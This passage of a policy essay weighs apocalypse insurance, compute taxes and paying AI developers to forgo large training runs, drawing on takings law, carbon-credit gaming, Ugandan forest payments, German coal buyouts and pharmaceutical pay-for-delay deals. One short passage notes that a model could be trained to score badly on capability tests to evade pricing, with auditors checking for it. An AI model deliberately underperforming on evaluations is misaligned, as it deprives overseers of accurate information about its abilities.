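A factory owner whose lead dust poisons the children next door should pay for the damage or stop, and he should carry insurance for any damage he couldn't afford. But ordinary insurance pays out after the disaster, and an apocalypse would leave nobody to collect. Developers should therefore pay everyone they put at risk before imposing the risk, and any developer that can't afford this has to stop.

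Supporters compare this to air travel. Every flight has a tiny chance of crashing into somebody's house, and in principle an airline could pay the people below a tiny amount for that risk. A developer would have to pay far more to train a frontier model because the danger is greater and reaches everyone. Trout's fee, by contrast, goes to the government, which promises to cover damage later.

How much developers would owe for the risk they impose depends heavily on the value placed on a life. One rough calculation uses a 0.38 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity before 2100, a figure attributed to forecasters with good records. If the world is worth 20 years of its economic output, or roughly $2,000 trillion, developers owe $7.6 trillion. That is about $100 billion a year over 77 years, or $950 in total for each person alive. But paying someone $950 to accept a 0.38 percent chance of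 death values their life at only $250,000. American regulators usually value a prevented death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, developers would owe each person $38,000, or about $13 trillion for 340 million Americans alone.

Those sums might stop development entirely, which many supporters would welcome. But they would also stop a project with a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of curing most diseases. A developer could try to offer a share of its future wealth instead of cash, but this would do very little to deter the training run because the promise costs the developer almost nothing today.

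The idea also faces the hold-out problem. If everyone has to agree, one person who refuses any sum can block the run. If officials set the price to avoid this, apocalypse insurance becomes a compute tax whose revenue the government shares among citizens.

Some strict libertarians also object to charging for a risk that hasn't harmed anyone yet. They count a threat as aggression only if it is immediate and obvious, because a government that can punish vague future dangers can punish almost anything. That worry is reasonable, but people get very little protection from a rule that lets others risk their lives until someone dies.

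Nozick raises further problems for any system that allows harm as long as someone pays. An $8 billion tax on C's run exactly compensates the public and leaves C the whole $4 billion gain. If C had needed the public's consent, the public might have bargained for $10 billion and kept half the gain. A tax equal to the harm is therefore generous to the developer, even though it leads to the right decision about whether to train.

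Nozick also considers fear. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month and would give you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. So would everyone else who heard about it, although most of them would never get the $2,000. Paying people in advance would partly answer this complaint. It wouldn't help with injuries that no amount of money can make good, and Nozick treats such injuries as a reason to forbid an act altogether.

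These arguments give the public a stronger moral claim than the developer when a training run could kill many people who never agreed to the risk. The public's claim is weaker when the danger is remote or disputed, because almost every new technology exposes somebody to a risk they didn't accept.

### Does paying concede the right?

Supporters of apocalypse insurance might object that paying developers to abstain implies they were entitled to endanger everyone. But in one clear historical case, people were paid to give up something they had no moral right to.

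When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, to compensate slave owners. The roughly 800,000 people the law freed received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. Parliament paid the owners because the law had long treated enslaved people as property and because the owners had enough influence to obstruct abolition. Training an AI model is not comparable to owning people, but the case shows that a government can pay people to give up a power they never had a moral right to.

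The compensation act still gave the owners' view official backing, because it referred to their "right" to the services of the people they enslaved. The United States eventually refused to compensate owners, and the Fourteenth Amendment voided any claim for the loss of a slave. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article on American property law, gives abolition as the clearest example of a legal system declaring that something was never legitimate property and paying its former holders nothing.

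An abstention contract could avoid Parliament's wording. Companies often settle lawsuits while denying wrongdoing, and a government could likewise pay a developer while stating that it recognises no right to train. It would admit only that training is legal today. A person may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but that doesn't mean the government owes them money when it changes the law.

The contract should also say that Congress may later ban large runs without further payment. Otherwise a developer that has received money for several years could argue that it had come to rely on the payments.

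### When would a training ban require compensation?

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a ban on large training runs counted as a taking, developers would have a legal right to payment, whatever the moral arguments.

A compute tax is unlikely to raise this problem because courts treat taxes as separate from takings, though calling something a tax doesn't settle the matter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake would be a taking even if Congress called it a tax, since it would give the government ownership and control. A charge per FLOP is much closer to an ordinary tax because it takes money but doesn't change who controls the company.

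Whether the government must compensate a developer for a ban depends on what the ban does to the developer's property. The government would normally owe compensation if it seized the developer's chips or forced the developer to lease them. A law that lets the developer keep its chips but forbids one use of them is a regulation, and the developer would have a much harder time winning compensation for it.

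The Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about land, that a regulation can automatically count as a taking if it wipes out all of a property's value. Courts have mostly limited the rule to land, and chips are movable goods. A developer would struggle to meet the test anyway, because chips that can't be used for a frontier run can still be used to run models for customers or train smaller ones. A temporary pause would be even harder to challenge, because in 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

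Courts decide most other cases with a looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. Judges consider how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

A developer could show a large loss, especially if it had signed long contracts for chips that it could no longer use fully. It would have more trouble showing that it reasonably expected to train without limits. A company that bought chips in 2020 might have had little reason to expect limits on training, but one that bought them after the delays and break-ins of 2026 would struggle to claim the same. A general safety rule also looks less like a taking than a seizure of property would.

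The government can also rely on the nuisance exception. *Per Se Non-Takings* explains that owners get no compensation for rules that forbid what nuisance law already forbids, since they never had a right to do those things. Older cases went further. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer after Kansas banned beer, because the state had judged beer harmful.

The closest parallel may be a nuclear fuel plant on which Allied-General spent more than $200 million in the 1970s, with encouragement from the Nixon administration. Later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. A federal appeals court refused compensation, reasoning that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. Similarly, the Supreme Court found no taking when the government closed gold mines during the Second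 World War to free their workers and equipment for copper mining.

Developers would reply that nobody has proved their runs dangerous and no court has treated training as a nuisance. Under *Lucas*, if a regulation strips land of all its value, the legislature can't defeat a claim for compensation just by declaring the banned use harmful. The Supreme Court has become friendlier to property owners since about 2010, as *Per Se Non-Takings* describes. Even so, a ban on large runs that left developers with their chips and existing models would probably not require compensation. The government's case would be weakest if it had no evidence of danger or singled out one company.

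Lawmakers can also prepare for losing a takings case. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, recommends that AI laws include a way for companies to claim compensation. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that had no such procedure, while the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes to arbitration first. Congress could therefore ban large runs, set up a claims process and pay only the developers that proved a taking. This would be a form of compulsory buyout, though the government might owe nothing.

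Musser's main concern is trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any actual secrets, and xAI appealed. A tax on compute would require detailed records of training runs, but Congress could reduce the legal risk by keeping them confidential. Under an abstention contract, the developer could agree in advance to what inspectors may see and publish.

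### State right-to-compute laws

Some state politicians want to protect computing more strongly than federal law does. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

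These laws make it harder for a state to limit training within its borders. Montana would have to show that a cap on large runs served a compelling interest and that no milder rule would be enough. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as compelling, but a judge might ask why the state hadn't tried safety tests or better security first. A steep compute tax could face the same challenge if a court decided that it restricted computing. A payment to forgo training probably would not, since the developer could refuse the money and train.

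State laws like Montana's do much less to stop Congress, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Montana's act also covers only lawful uses, which would exclude a run that federal law prohibited. The act might still matter in a takings case, because judges often look to state law to decide what counts as property. A developer in Montana could argue that the state had encouraged it to expect freedom to train. That argument would be strongest for a company that built its data centre after the act passed and before Congress showed any interest in a ban.

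## What happened when people were paid not to act

Even if a government has no legal duty to compensate developers when it bans large runs, it may still choose to pay them. Chemical plants, forest owners, farmers, coal companies and drug makers have all taken money to forgo some activity. One programme roughly halved tree loss, while another apparently led factories to make extra waste gas so that they could be paid to destroy it.

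### Why the buyer waits and the owner keeps the threat alive

Someone who wants a forest left standing is in no hurry to pay, because they already have what they want, unlike someone who wants a car, who has to buy it before driving it. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, calls such a forest a conservation good. Its owner is tempted to cut it down, even though the buyer would lose more than the owner would gain.

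In Harstad's model, a forest owner who expects an offer soon leaves the trees alone and waits for it. The buyer then sees that the forest is in no danger and puts off paying. But if the buyer never intends to pay, the owner cuts the trees. Neither can stick to a predictable plan, so each acts at random, with a probability just high enough to keep the other undecided.

The same model can describe a developer with a planned run. Let V be what the run is worth to the developer, H the harm it does to the public, P the price the government would pay, and r the yearly interest rate. If P is below H but more than (1 + r) × V, then:

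chance that the government buys in a given year = r × V ÷ (P − V)

chance that the developer trains that year, if the government hasn't bought = r × P ÷ ((1 + r) × H − P)

Developer A, from the earlier examples, has a training run worth $2 billion that would cause $8 billion of expected harm. With a price of $5 billion and interest at 10 percent, the government has about a 7 percent chance of buying each year. If it doesn't buy, A has about a 13 percent chance of training. The government eventually buys in about 35 percent of cases and A trains in the other 65 percent, although a deal would have left the two sides $6 billion better off together.

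A can improve its position by making the run more profitable, for example by reserving chips or signing up customers. If the run's value rose to $3 billion and the price stayed the same, the yearly chance of a purchase would rise to 15 percent. Each extra dollar of value is worth $1.10 to A, compared with $1 if nobody wanted to stop the run, so A has a strong reason to keep threatening to go ahead with it. A gains nothing by making the run more harmful, because any increase in the price lowers the chance of a purchase enough to cancel the gain.

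If the price were as low as $2.1 billion, A would rather train now than wait a year for the money, so the government could not delay buying. That is a practical reason, besides Nozick's moral one, to keep a payment close to what the developer gives up.

Harstad gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where villagers agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

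His result depends on the buyer being free to avoid negotiating. If the buyer had to negotiate, the two would agree immediately, so a law requiring officials to make an offer by a set date could prevent much of the delay. Several possible buyers make the delay worse, because each hopes another will pay.

A government can't buy a developer's restraint permanently, because the developer can always plan another run, so an abstention payment works more like rent. In Harstad's model, the waiting game returns whenever a rental contract ends, and the owner eventually cuts the forest. Longer contracts reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016), the published version, concludes that leasing is better than buying only when the owner has a lot to gain from cutting and the forest would be expensive for the buyer to protect.

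In the model, everyone knows what the forest is worth and can see when its owner cuts it, but a developer can hide its expected profits and its progress. A training run also loses value as rivals catch up, so a developer has less reason than a forest owner to wait for an offer. The government also has a reason to wait before offering payment, since OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without being paid.

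### Waste gas made to be destroyed

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts elsewhere. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air.

By the start of 2008, more than half of all credits issued had gone to factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also an ingredient of Teflon. Making it produces some HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the planet 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The baseline rested on the assumption that without the credits these factories would release all their HFC-23, as factories in developing countries had always done.

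According to Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, a kilogram of HCFC-22 sold for about €1.60. Making it produced about 30 grams of waste HFC-23, which cost 9 cents to destroy and earned €3.51 in credits at €10 each. A factory could therefore earn more than twice as much from destroying the HFC-23 as from selling the HCFC-22.

Officials saw the danger and tried to limit it. They admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and excluded new plants and added capacity. They also capped the waste a plant could count in its baseline at 3 percent of its HCFC-22 output. The American company DuPont, which had cut its own waste to 1.3 percent, wanted that figure as the limit. At DuPont's rate, a kilogram of HCFC-22 would have earned only €1.52 in credits, so a plant running at 3 percent earned an extra €2 per kilogram from the additional waste.

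According to Wara, the 19 participating plants reported average waste of 2.99 percent, almost exactly the limit. Their output grew by 50 percent during the baseline period, while market analysts had predicted 33 percent. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, since demand for refrigerant might explain the growth. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, by Lambert Schneider, offers a better test because it compares periods with and without credits. It reports that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it.

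A similar comparison comes from Russia, where plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for industrialised countries. Three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, dropped safeguards from their project documents in 2011. They then produced more waste gas than ever before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, which describes Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015). Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that output of the main product did not rise to match at two or more of the plants. Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, and a Russian carbon-market expert rejected the accusation, according to The Daily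 Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*.

The CDM did get nearly all the HCFC-22 plants operating in the developing world in 2005 to join and begin destroying a gas they had previously released. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some plants received too many credits and others too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the total may have been about right even though some plants inflated their baselines.

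The price was still far too high. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would cost about $31 million a year, and he expected rich countries to pay €250 million to €750 million for it. China taxed its plants' income from the credits at 65 percent. If it had ordered the plants to destroy the gas, they would have lost the credits and the government would have lost the tax revenue. Payments to AI developers could likewise give companies, and any government that taxes the payments, a reason to oppose a legal limit on large training runs.

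Credits for nitrous oxide worked much better. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judge that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits probably paid for cuts that would have happened anyway. Of the six largest project types they examined in detail, only destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants did well overall. A nitric acid plant ordinarily has no reason to destroy this gas unless someone pays or orders it to.

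Like the HFC-23 plants, frontier AI developers are few, and officials could measure what they do. The credits failed because nobody could measure how much gas the plants would have made without them. Extra HFC-23 costs almost nothing to make, while a frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer would spend much more to inflate its baseline by training. Inflating it would be cheap, though, if officials accepted announced plans as evidence. A developer could also carry out a cancelled run the following year, whereas a factory can't release gas it has already destroyed.

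### Forest owners in Uganda

The best evidence in favour of payment comes from a randomised trial in western Uganda. Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, studied 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages and chose 60 of the villages for the programme by public lottery. For two years from 2011, owners in those villages could earn 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) a year for each hectare they didn't clear, provided they enrolled all the primary forest they owned. A local conservation charity made spot checks and paid the owners in cash at the end of each year.

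The 61 villages without the programme provided a baseline, so the charity didn't need to guess how much each owner would have cut. Satellite images detailed enough to pick out single trees showed that, over about a year and a half, those villages lost 9.1 percent of their tree cover, while villages with the programme lost 4.2 percent.

Only 32 percent of the eligible owners joined, and 88 percent of those kept their forest. Owners who seemed likely to clear their land joined at about the same rate as the rest. Jayachandran and colleagues calculate that the programme would have saved no trees if only the owners least likely to clear their land had joined, even with everyone keeping their promises.

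Poor publicity may have helped here. Most of the owners who stayed out said they hadn't heard of the programme or didn't know what it involved, so they hadn't rejected it after calculating that clearing would pay better. AI developers would all hear about an abstention payment and have accountants to assess it. Those with no serious plans to train would probably sign first.

Jayachandran and colleagues also looked for leakage and found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land. They couldn't rule out extra cutting outside the region. The scheme probably left some poorer neighbours worse off, because owners who joined let fewer people gather firewood on their land.

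An owner who spares a tree this year can cut it down next year, so the programme's value depends on what happened after the payments stopped. The researchers had no data on that and tried three assumptions:

| After the programme ends | Benefit for each dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| Owners clear everything they had put off immediately | $0.80 |
| Owners clear faster than normal until they catch up four years later | $2.40 |
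| Owners return to their normal rate and never catch up | $14.80 |

The programme cost 46 cents for each ton of carbon dioxide it delayed, including 26 cents for administration. It would still have lost money if the owners had made up the delayed emissions at once.

A paused developer could probably catch up faster than a forest owner, unless its contract stopped it from stockpiling chips during the pause.

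Monitoring would also be harder. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't distinguish a large training run from ordinary work for customers. A government could still copy two of the Ugandan rules by requiring full enrolment and paying only at the end of the year.

### Farmland that the US government retires

The Conservation Reserve Program is the farm payment program most like paying AI developers to forgo large training runs. Under the program, the US government spends about $2 billion a year renting cropland from farmers for ten to fifteen years, and the farmers plant grass or trees on it instead of crops. Only land with a history of growing crops qualifies, and that history acts as a baseline. Farmers submit bids, which officials score on environmental benefit and cost.

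*Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu, 2000) found that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers ploughed 20 acres they hadn't been using for crops. Retiring land can raise crop prices, which encourages farmers to plant more elsewhere, and a farmer with less cropland may turn to other land on the same farm. By Wu's figures, the new cropland cancelled 9 percent of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14 percent of its reduction in wind erosion, so the programme kept most of its benefit.

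Other economists disputed even that. Bucholtz and Roberts (2002), in *Slippage or Spurious Correlation*, point out that most retired land is poorer than average. Farmers are more likely to take poor land in and out of production anyway, so an area with a lot of retired land might also have a lot of newly ploughed land without one causing the other. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, repeated Wu's analysis, corrected for this and other problems, and found no convincing evidence that the programme led farmers to plough new land. Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that their central criticism didn't fit the programme's rules or data. Roberts and Bucholtz published a further rebuttal in 2006.

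A later study, *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, used census records for individual farms, which avoids some of the problems of comparing whole regions. It finds that farmers who retired only part of their land converted, on average, 25 percent of their uncropped land to crops as a result. Wu's figure is a percentage of a different quantity, so this finding doesn't confirm it. The finding does suggest that when a contract covers only part of what people control, they shift the activity to the rest.

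Additionality may be a bigger problem. *Additionality and asymmetric information in environmental markets* compares land in bids that barely won with land in bids that barely lost. The two are much alike, so the losing land shows what would have happened on the winning land without a contract. Three out of four of these narrow winners would have left their land uncropped anyway. If each received $100 an acre, the government would spend $400 for each acre it took out of production. The estimate applies to bids near the cut-off and could be too high or too low for the programme as a whole.

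The study proposes auctions that also score each bid by how much the contract is likely to change what happens on the land. This works reasonably well when the prediction is based on things the farmer can't alter, such as the soil. But officials would have to predict an AI developer's behaviour from its chips, staff and customer contracts, all of which it can acquire. If they favoured developers that looked ready to train, they would strengthen the incentive in Harstad's model to make the run more valuable.

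Hundreds of thousands of farms can join a scheme that pays them not to plant, so no single farmer can hold up the programme, whereas one frontier AI developer might. A developer can also resume an abandoned run with better methods when its contract ends, while a farmer can't grow ten years of missed crops. But just as a farmer paid to leave some land idle can plough the rest, a developer paid to skip one kind of training could move its chips to another.

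### Germany's coal plants

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038. For plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, the government negotiated €4.35 billion in compensation with two companies, €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. Operators of hard coal plants mostly competed for compensation in reverse auctions.

In the first auction, in September 2020, the government set a ceiling of €165,000 per megawatt of capacity. The winners asked for about €66,000 on average, and the government closed some 4,800 megawatts for about €317 million. Officials ranked bids by the price per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, based on each plant's recent emissions, which made it harder for plants that rarely ran to win. Operators had good reason to take a modest sum early, because the ceiling fell in later rounds and the law allowed the government to close the remaining plants without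 compensation.

Most of the argument was about the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the payments. Power stations in Europe have to buy permits for their carbon emissions, and critics said that rising permit prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. One of the first auction's winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015. Vattenfall had already written down much of its value. The government can be seen as having paid for a closure that would soon have happened anyway, or as having bought out a modern plant cheaply because its owner had lost confidence in it.

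In March 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation into the lignite payments. It doubted that Germany needed to compensate the companies for profits they expected far in the future, and it questioned the fuel and carbon prices used in the calculations. Unlike in Uganda, there was no control group, so the dispute depended on forecasts.

The forecasts changed in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe and power prices jumped, making coal plants much more profitable. RWE agreed to stop using coal by 2030 for the same €2.6 billion, but it kept two units that were due to close in 2022 running until March 2024. The Commission approved RWE's compensation in December 2023. In 2024 the German government announced a provisional deal in which LEAG would receive €1.2 billion for fixed costs, such as restoring mines and supporting workers, and up to €550 million more only if its plants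 would have been profitable.

A government could use a similar clause for training runs. It might pay a developer part of the money for cancelling a run and the rest a year later, if models of similar size had been profitable. A developer with a hopeless project would have less to gain by offering to cancel it. But a contract that pays more when large models do well could leave taxpayers with a very large bill.

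Germany's case is closer to AI than Uganda's because the government negotiated with a handful of informed companies. But German officials were dealing with existing power stations, whose output they could meter and whose recent history they knew. A developer's next run exists only in plans and may be many times larger than its previous ones. An owner who demolishes a coal plant can't easily reopen it, whereas a developer paid to cancel a run still has the data centre.

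### Drug makers that paid rivals to wait

Companies have also bought delay from their competitors. An American company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can challenge the patent before it expires, and the first to do so can win 180 days as the only generic seller. Sometimes the patent's owner ends the challenge by paying the generic company to stay off the market for a while. Lawyers call this a reverse payment, because normally the party accused of infringing a patent pays.

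The US Supreme Court considered an alleged payment to delay a generic drug in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay's patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, ran into 2021. Actavis had approval for a generic version but agreed in 2006 not to sell it until August 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said that Solvay had agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies $72 million in total. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the FTC said those services were worth little.

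The Court ruled that judges must assess such payments case by case. A large payment without a good explanation suggests that the patent owner doubts the patent would survive the challenge and is sharing its monopoly profits to avoid a ruling on it.

A 2010 study by FTC staff compared patent settlements that included payments with settlements that didn't. Generic drugs arrived almost 17 months later on average when the deal included a payment, and the staff estimated that the delays cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. Payments weren't assigned at random, so differences between the patents might explain part of the gap. After the Supreme Court's decision, the number of settlements that looked like payments for delay fell from 40 in fiscal year 2012 to 14 in 2015.

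These payments worked very well for the companies that made them. Cephalon, which sold the sleep-disorder drug Provigil, reached settlements with four generic companies in 2005 and 2006 that kept their versions off the market until 2012. There are about as many frontier AI developers as there were generic companies in those settlements. Cephalon could afford the payments because keeping prices high brought in more than they cost. A government that pays developers to forgo large training runs earns no such profit and has to fund the payments with taxes.

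A generic company's plans were also hard to fake, because it has to show regulators that its product matches the original. Anyone can see when a drug goes on sale. No regulator gives training runs similar advance approval, and a company can train a model without releasing it. The patent owner also benefited from the delay itself, whereas a pause in training helps only if safety research continues.

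The case also gives reason for caution about who pays. A leading developer that paid its rivals to hold back would protect its own market position, and competition authorities would have good reason to object. A government paying for safety has a better motive, but it should state exactly what it is paying for, since Solvay's contracts with its rivals show how easily a payment for delay can be described as a payment for services.

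### The conditions under which payment worked

No case met every condition below, but the more successful payments met several of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | How well a large training run fits |
|---|---|---|
| The people paid would otherwise have acted | In Uganda, owners likely to clear their land joined as often as others | Poorly, because developers without serious plans have the most reason to sign |
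| They couldn't cheaply create more of what the buyer paid to stop | German plants already existed, and nitric acid plants had no reason to destroy nitrous oxide unpaid | Well if officials count only past runs, poorly if they accept announced ones |
| The contract covered everything they controlled | Ugandan owners had to enrol all their primary forest | Possible, if the contract includes rented chips and every stage of training |
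| The buyer could check before paying | The Ugandan charity made spot checks and paid at the end of the year | Possible with inspectors inside the company |
| The price stayed near what they gave up | German operators had to compete, under a falling ceiling | Hard, because only the developer knows what its run is worth |
| They couldn't quickly make up for the delay | Owners who demolish a coal plant can't easily reopen it | Poorly, unless the contract also limits preparation during the pause |

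## Can a price on compute carry the risk, or is a legal limit needed?

A ton of HFC-23 causes the same warming whichever factory releases it, so climate officials were at least basing payments on a good measure of harm. The same amount of compute, however, can produce a dangerous model or a harmless one, and a compute tax or an abstention payment treats the two alike. If compute tracks danger poorly, or if nobody can say how large the danger is, a legal limit on training may work better than a price.

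### How closely compute tracks danger

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for strict limits on compute, though they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, but anyone can count operations, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy".

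Until mid-2025, more capable models generally took larger training runs, but the relationship was loose. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while the largest runs that year exceeded 10^26. Under a tax of $2 per 10^18 FLOP with no threshold, DeepSeek would have owed $8 million and the developer of a 10^26-FLOP run $200 million, though nobody has shown that the model from the larger run was 25 times as dangerous.

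Better methods explain part of the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and the tax on it would drop from $200 million to about $7.4 million. Trout's effective compute corrects for this, but only if officials choose the right efficiency factor, and any error compounds each year. If efficiency improves fivefold a year and officials assume threefold, after three years they will count less than a quarter of the effective compute. If efficiency only doubles each year, they will count more than three times the true amount.

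Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An agency that updated its factor once a year could fall far behind after a discovery like that.

A tax on final training runs also misses much of the work that makes a model capable. On Epoch AI's estimates, such a tax would have been lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and less capable model. It would also miss experiments and other work outside final runs, even though this work used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A tax on all research compute would cover this work, but it would also tax safety research. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because most research probably improves both.

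Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, as OpenAI does with its o-series models. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. A training tax doesn't cover the computing used to answer questions, and extending the tax to it would raise the price of ordinary use.

A developer that uses distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, reports only its own FLOP, although its model's ability comes partly from the stronger model's training run. AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A law could add the stronger model's compute to the developer's total, but then the developer of a small model that had learned a few skills from a 10^26-FLOP model would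 owe almost as much tax as the larger model's developer.

Officials could instead measure models' abilities directly. AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar index that combines many tests, along with private tests that developers can't prepare for. A developer might deliberately train its model to score badly on these tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the developer's research for signs of cheating.

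Officials can't test a model before it exists. If the danger begins when training ends, a charge based on test results comes too late to prevent it. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which planned runs officials should examine than for setting what each developer pays.

### The first run at a new scale

Another objection is that a flat price is the same for the first run at a new scale as for the tenth. Carbon taxes suit cars because each extra car does about as much harm as the last. In AI, the first developer to reach a new level of ability creates a new danger and shows competitors that it can be done. A developer that reaches the same level a year later may add much less danger.

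Suppose the first run at a new scale does $8 billion of expected harm and each of the next four does $1 billion. A uniform charge that covered the total harm would be $2.4 billion per run. If the first run was worth $5 billion to its developer, the developer would pay the charge and go ahead, despite the $8 billion of expected harm. A later developer whose run was worth $2 billion would cancel it, even though its expected harm was only $1 billion.

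Officials could tie the tax to the size of the largest existing model, so that the first developer to exceed it pays more. Developers would then have a reason to let someone else go first. This would slow frontier development but could leave the lead to the company least deterred by the cost. Paying developers to forgo large training runs has a similar problem. The government gains most by paying the leader, but once the leader accepts, the company in second place could take the lead and has to be paid as well.

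The objection is weaker when the main danger is misuse, because each extra company with a dangerous model gives criminals another place to steal it from. Nobody has measured how quickly the added risk declines after the first run, so any schedule of falling charges would be a guess.

### What rate would the risk justify?

At the $10 million per life that US regulators commonly use, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, or $80 million billion. A Pigouvian tax on a run would then be:

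charge = 8 billion × $10 million × the chance of extinction that the run adds

| Added chance of extinction | Charge for the run | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $80 million | About a sixth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 |
| One in 400 million | $200 million | The charge in the earlier example of a 10^26-FLOP run |
| One in 10 million | $8 billion | The price in the example with four developers |
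| One in a million | $80 billion | More than OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 |

An $80 million tax on a training run would barely affect a company with OpenAI's budget. An $80 billion tax would effectively ban the run, unless investors expected the model to earn at least that much.

No available evidence can distinguish between these probabilities. AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure by testing parts and studying past flights, but nobody has comparable data for estimating the chance that an AI system causes extinction.

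Even a low estimate of the total risk can imply a very high tax. If the total chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, spread evenly over 1,000 large runs, each run adds a one-in-a-million risk and the tax on it is $80 billion. A tax of $80 million per run would imply a total risk of one in a million across all 1,000 runs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was much higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question.

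The charge depends more on the probability than on the value placed on a life. Valuing a life at $1 million instead of $10 million cuts the charge tenfold, while lowering the probability from one in a million to one in a billion cuts it a thousandfold. Counting future generations would raise the charge, and counting lives that AI saves would lower it. If a run sped up medicine enough to cut everyone's chance of dying by one in a million, that benefit would cancel the $80 billion charge. Jones notes that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

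### What Jones thinks safety is worth

Jones, a Stanford economist, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much Americans should spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

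How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, the best level satisfies:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

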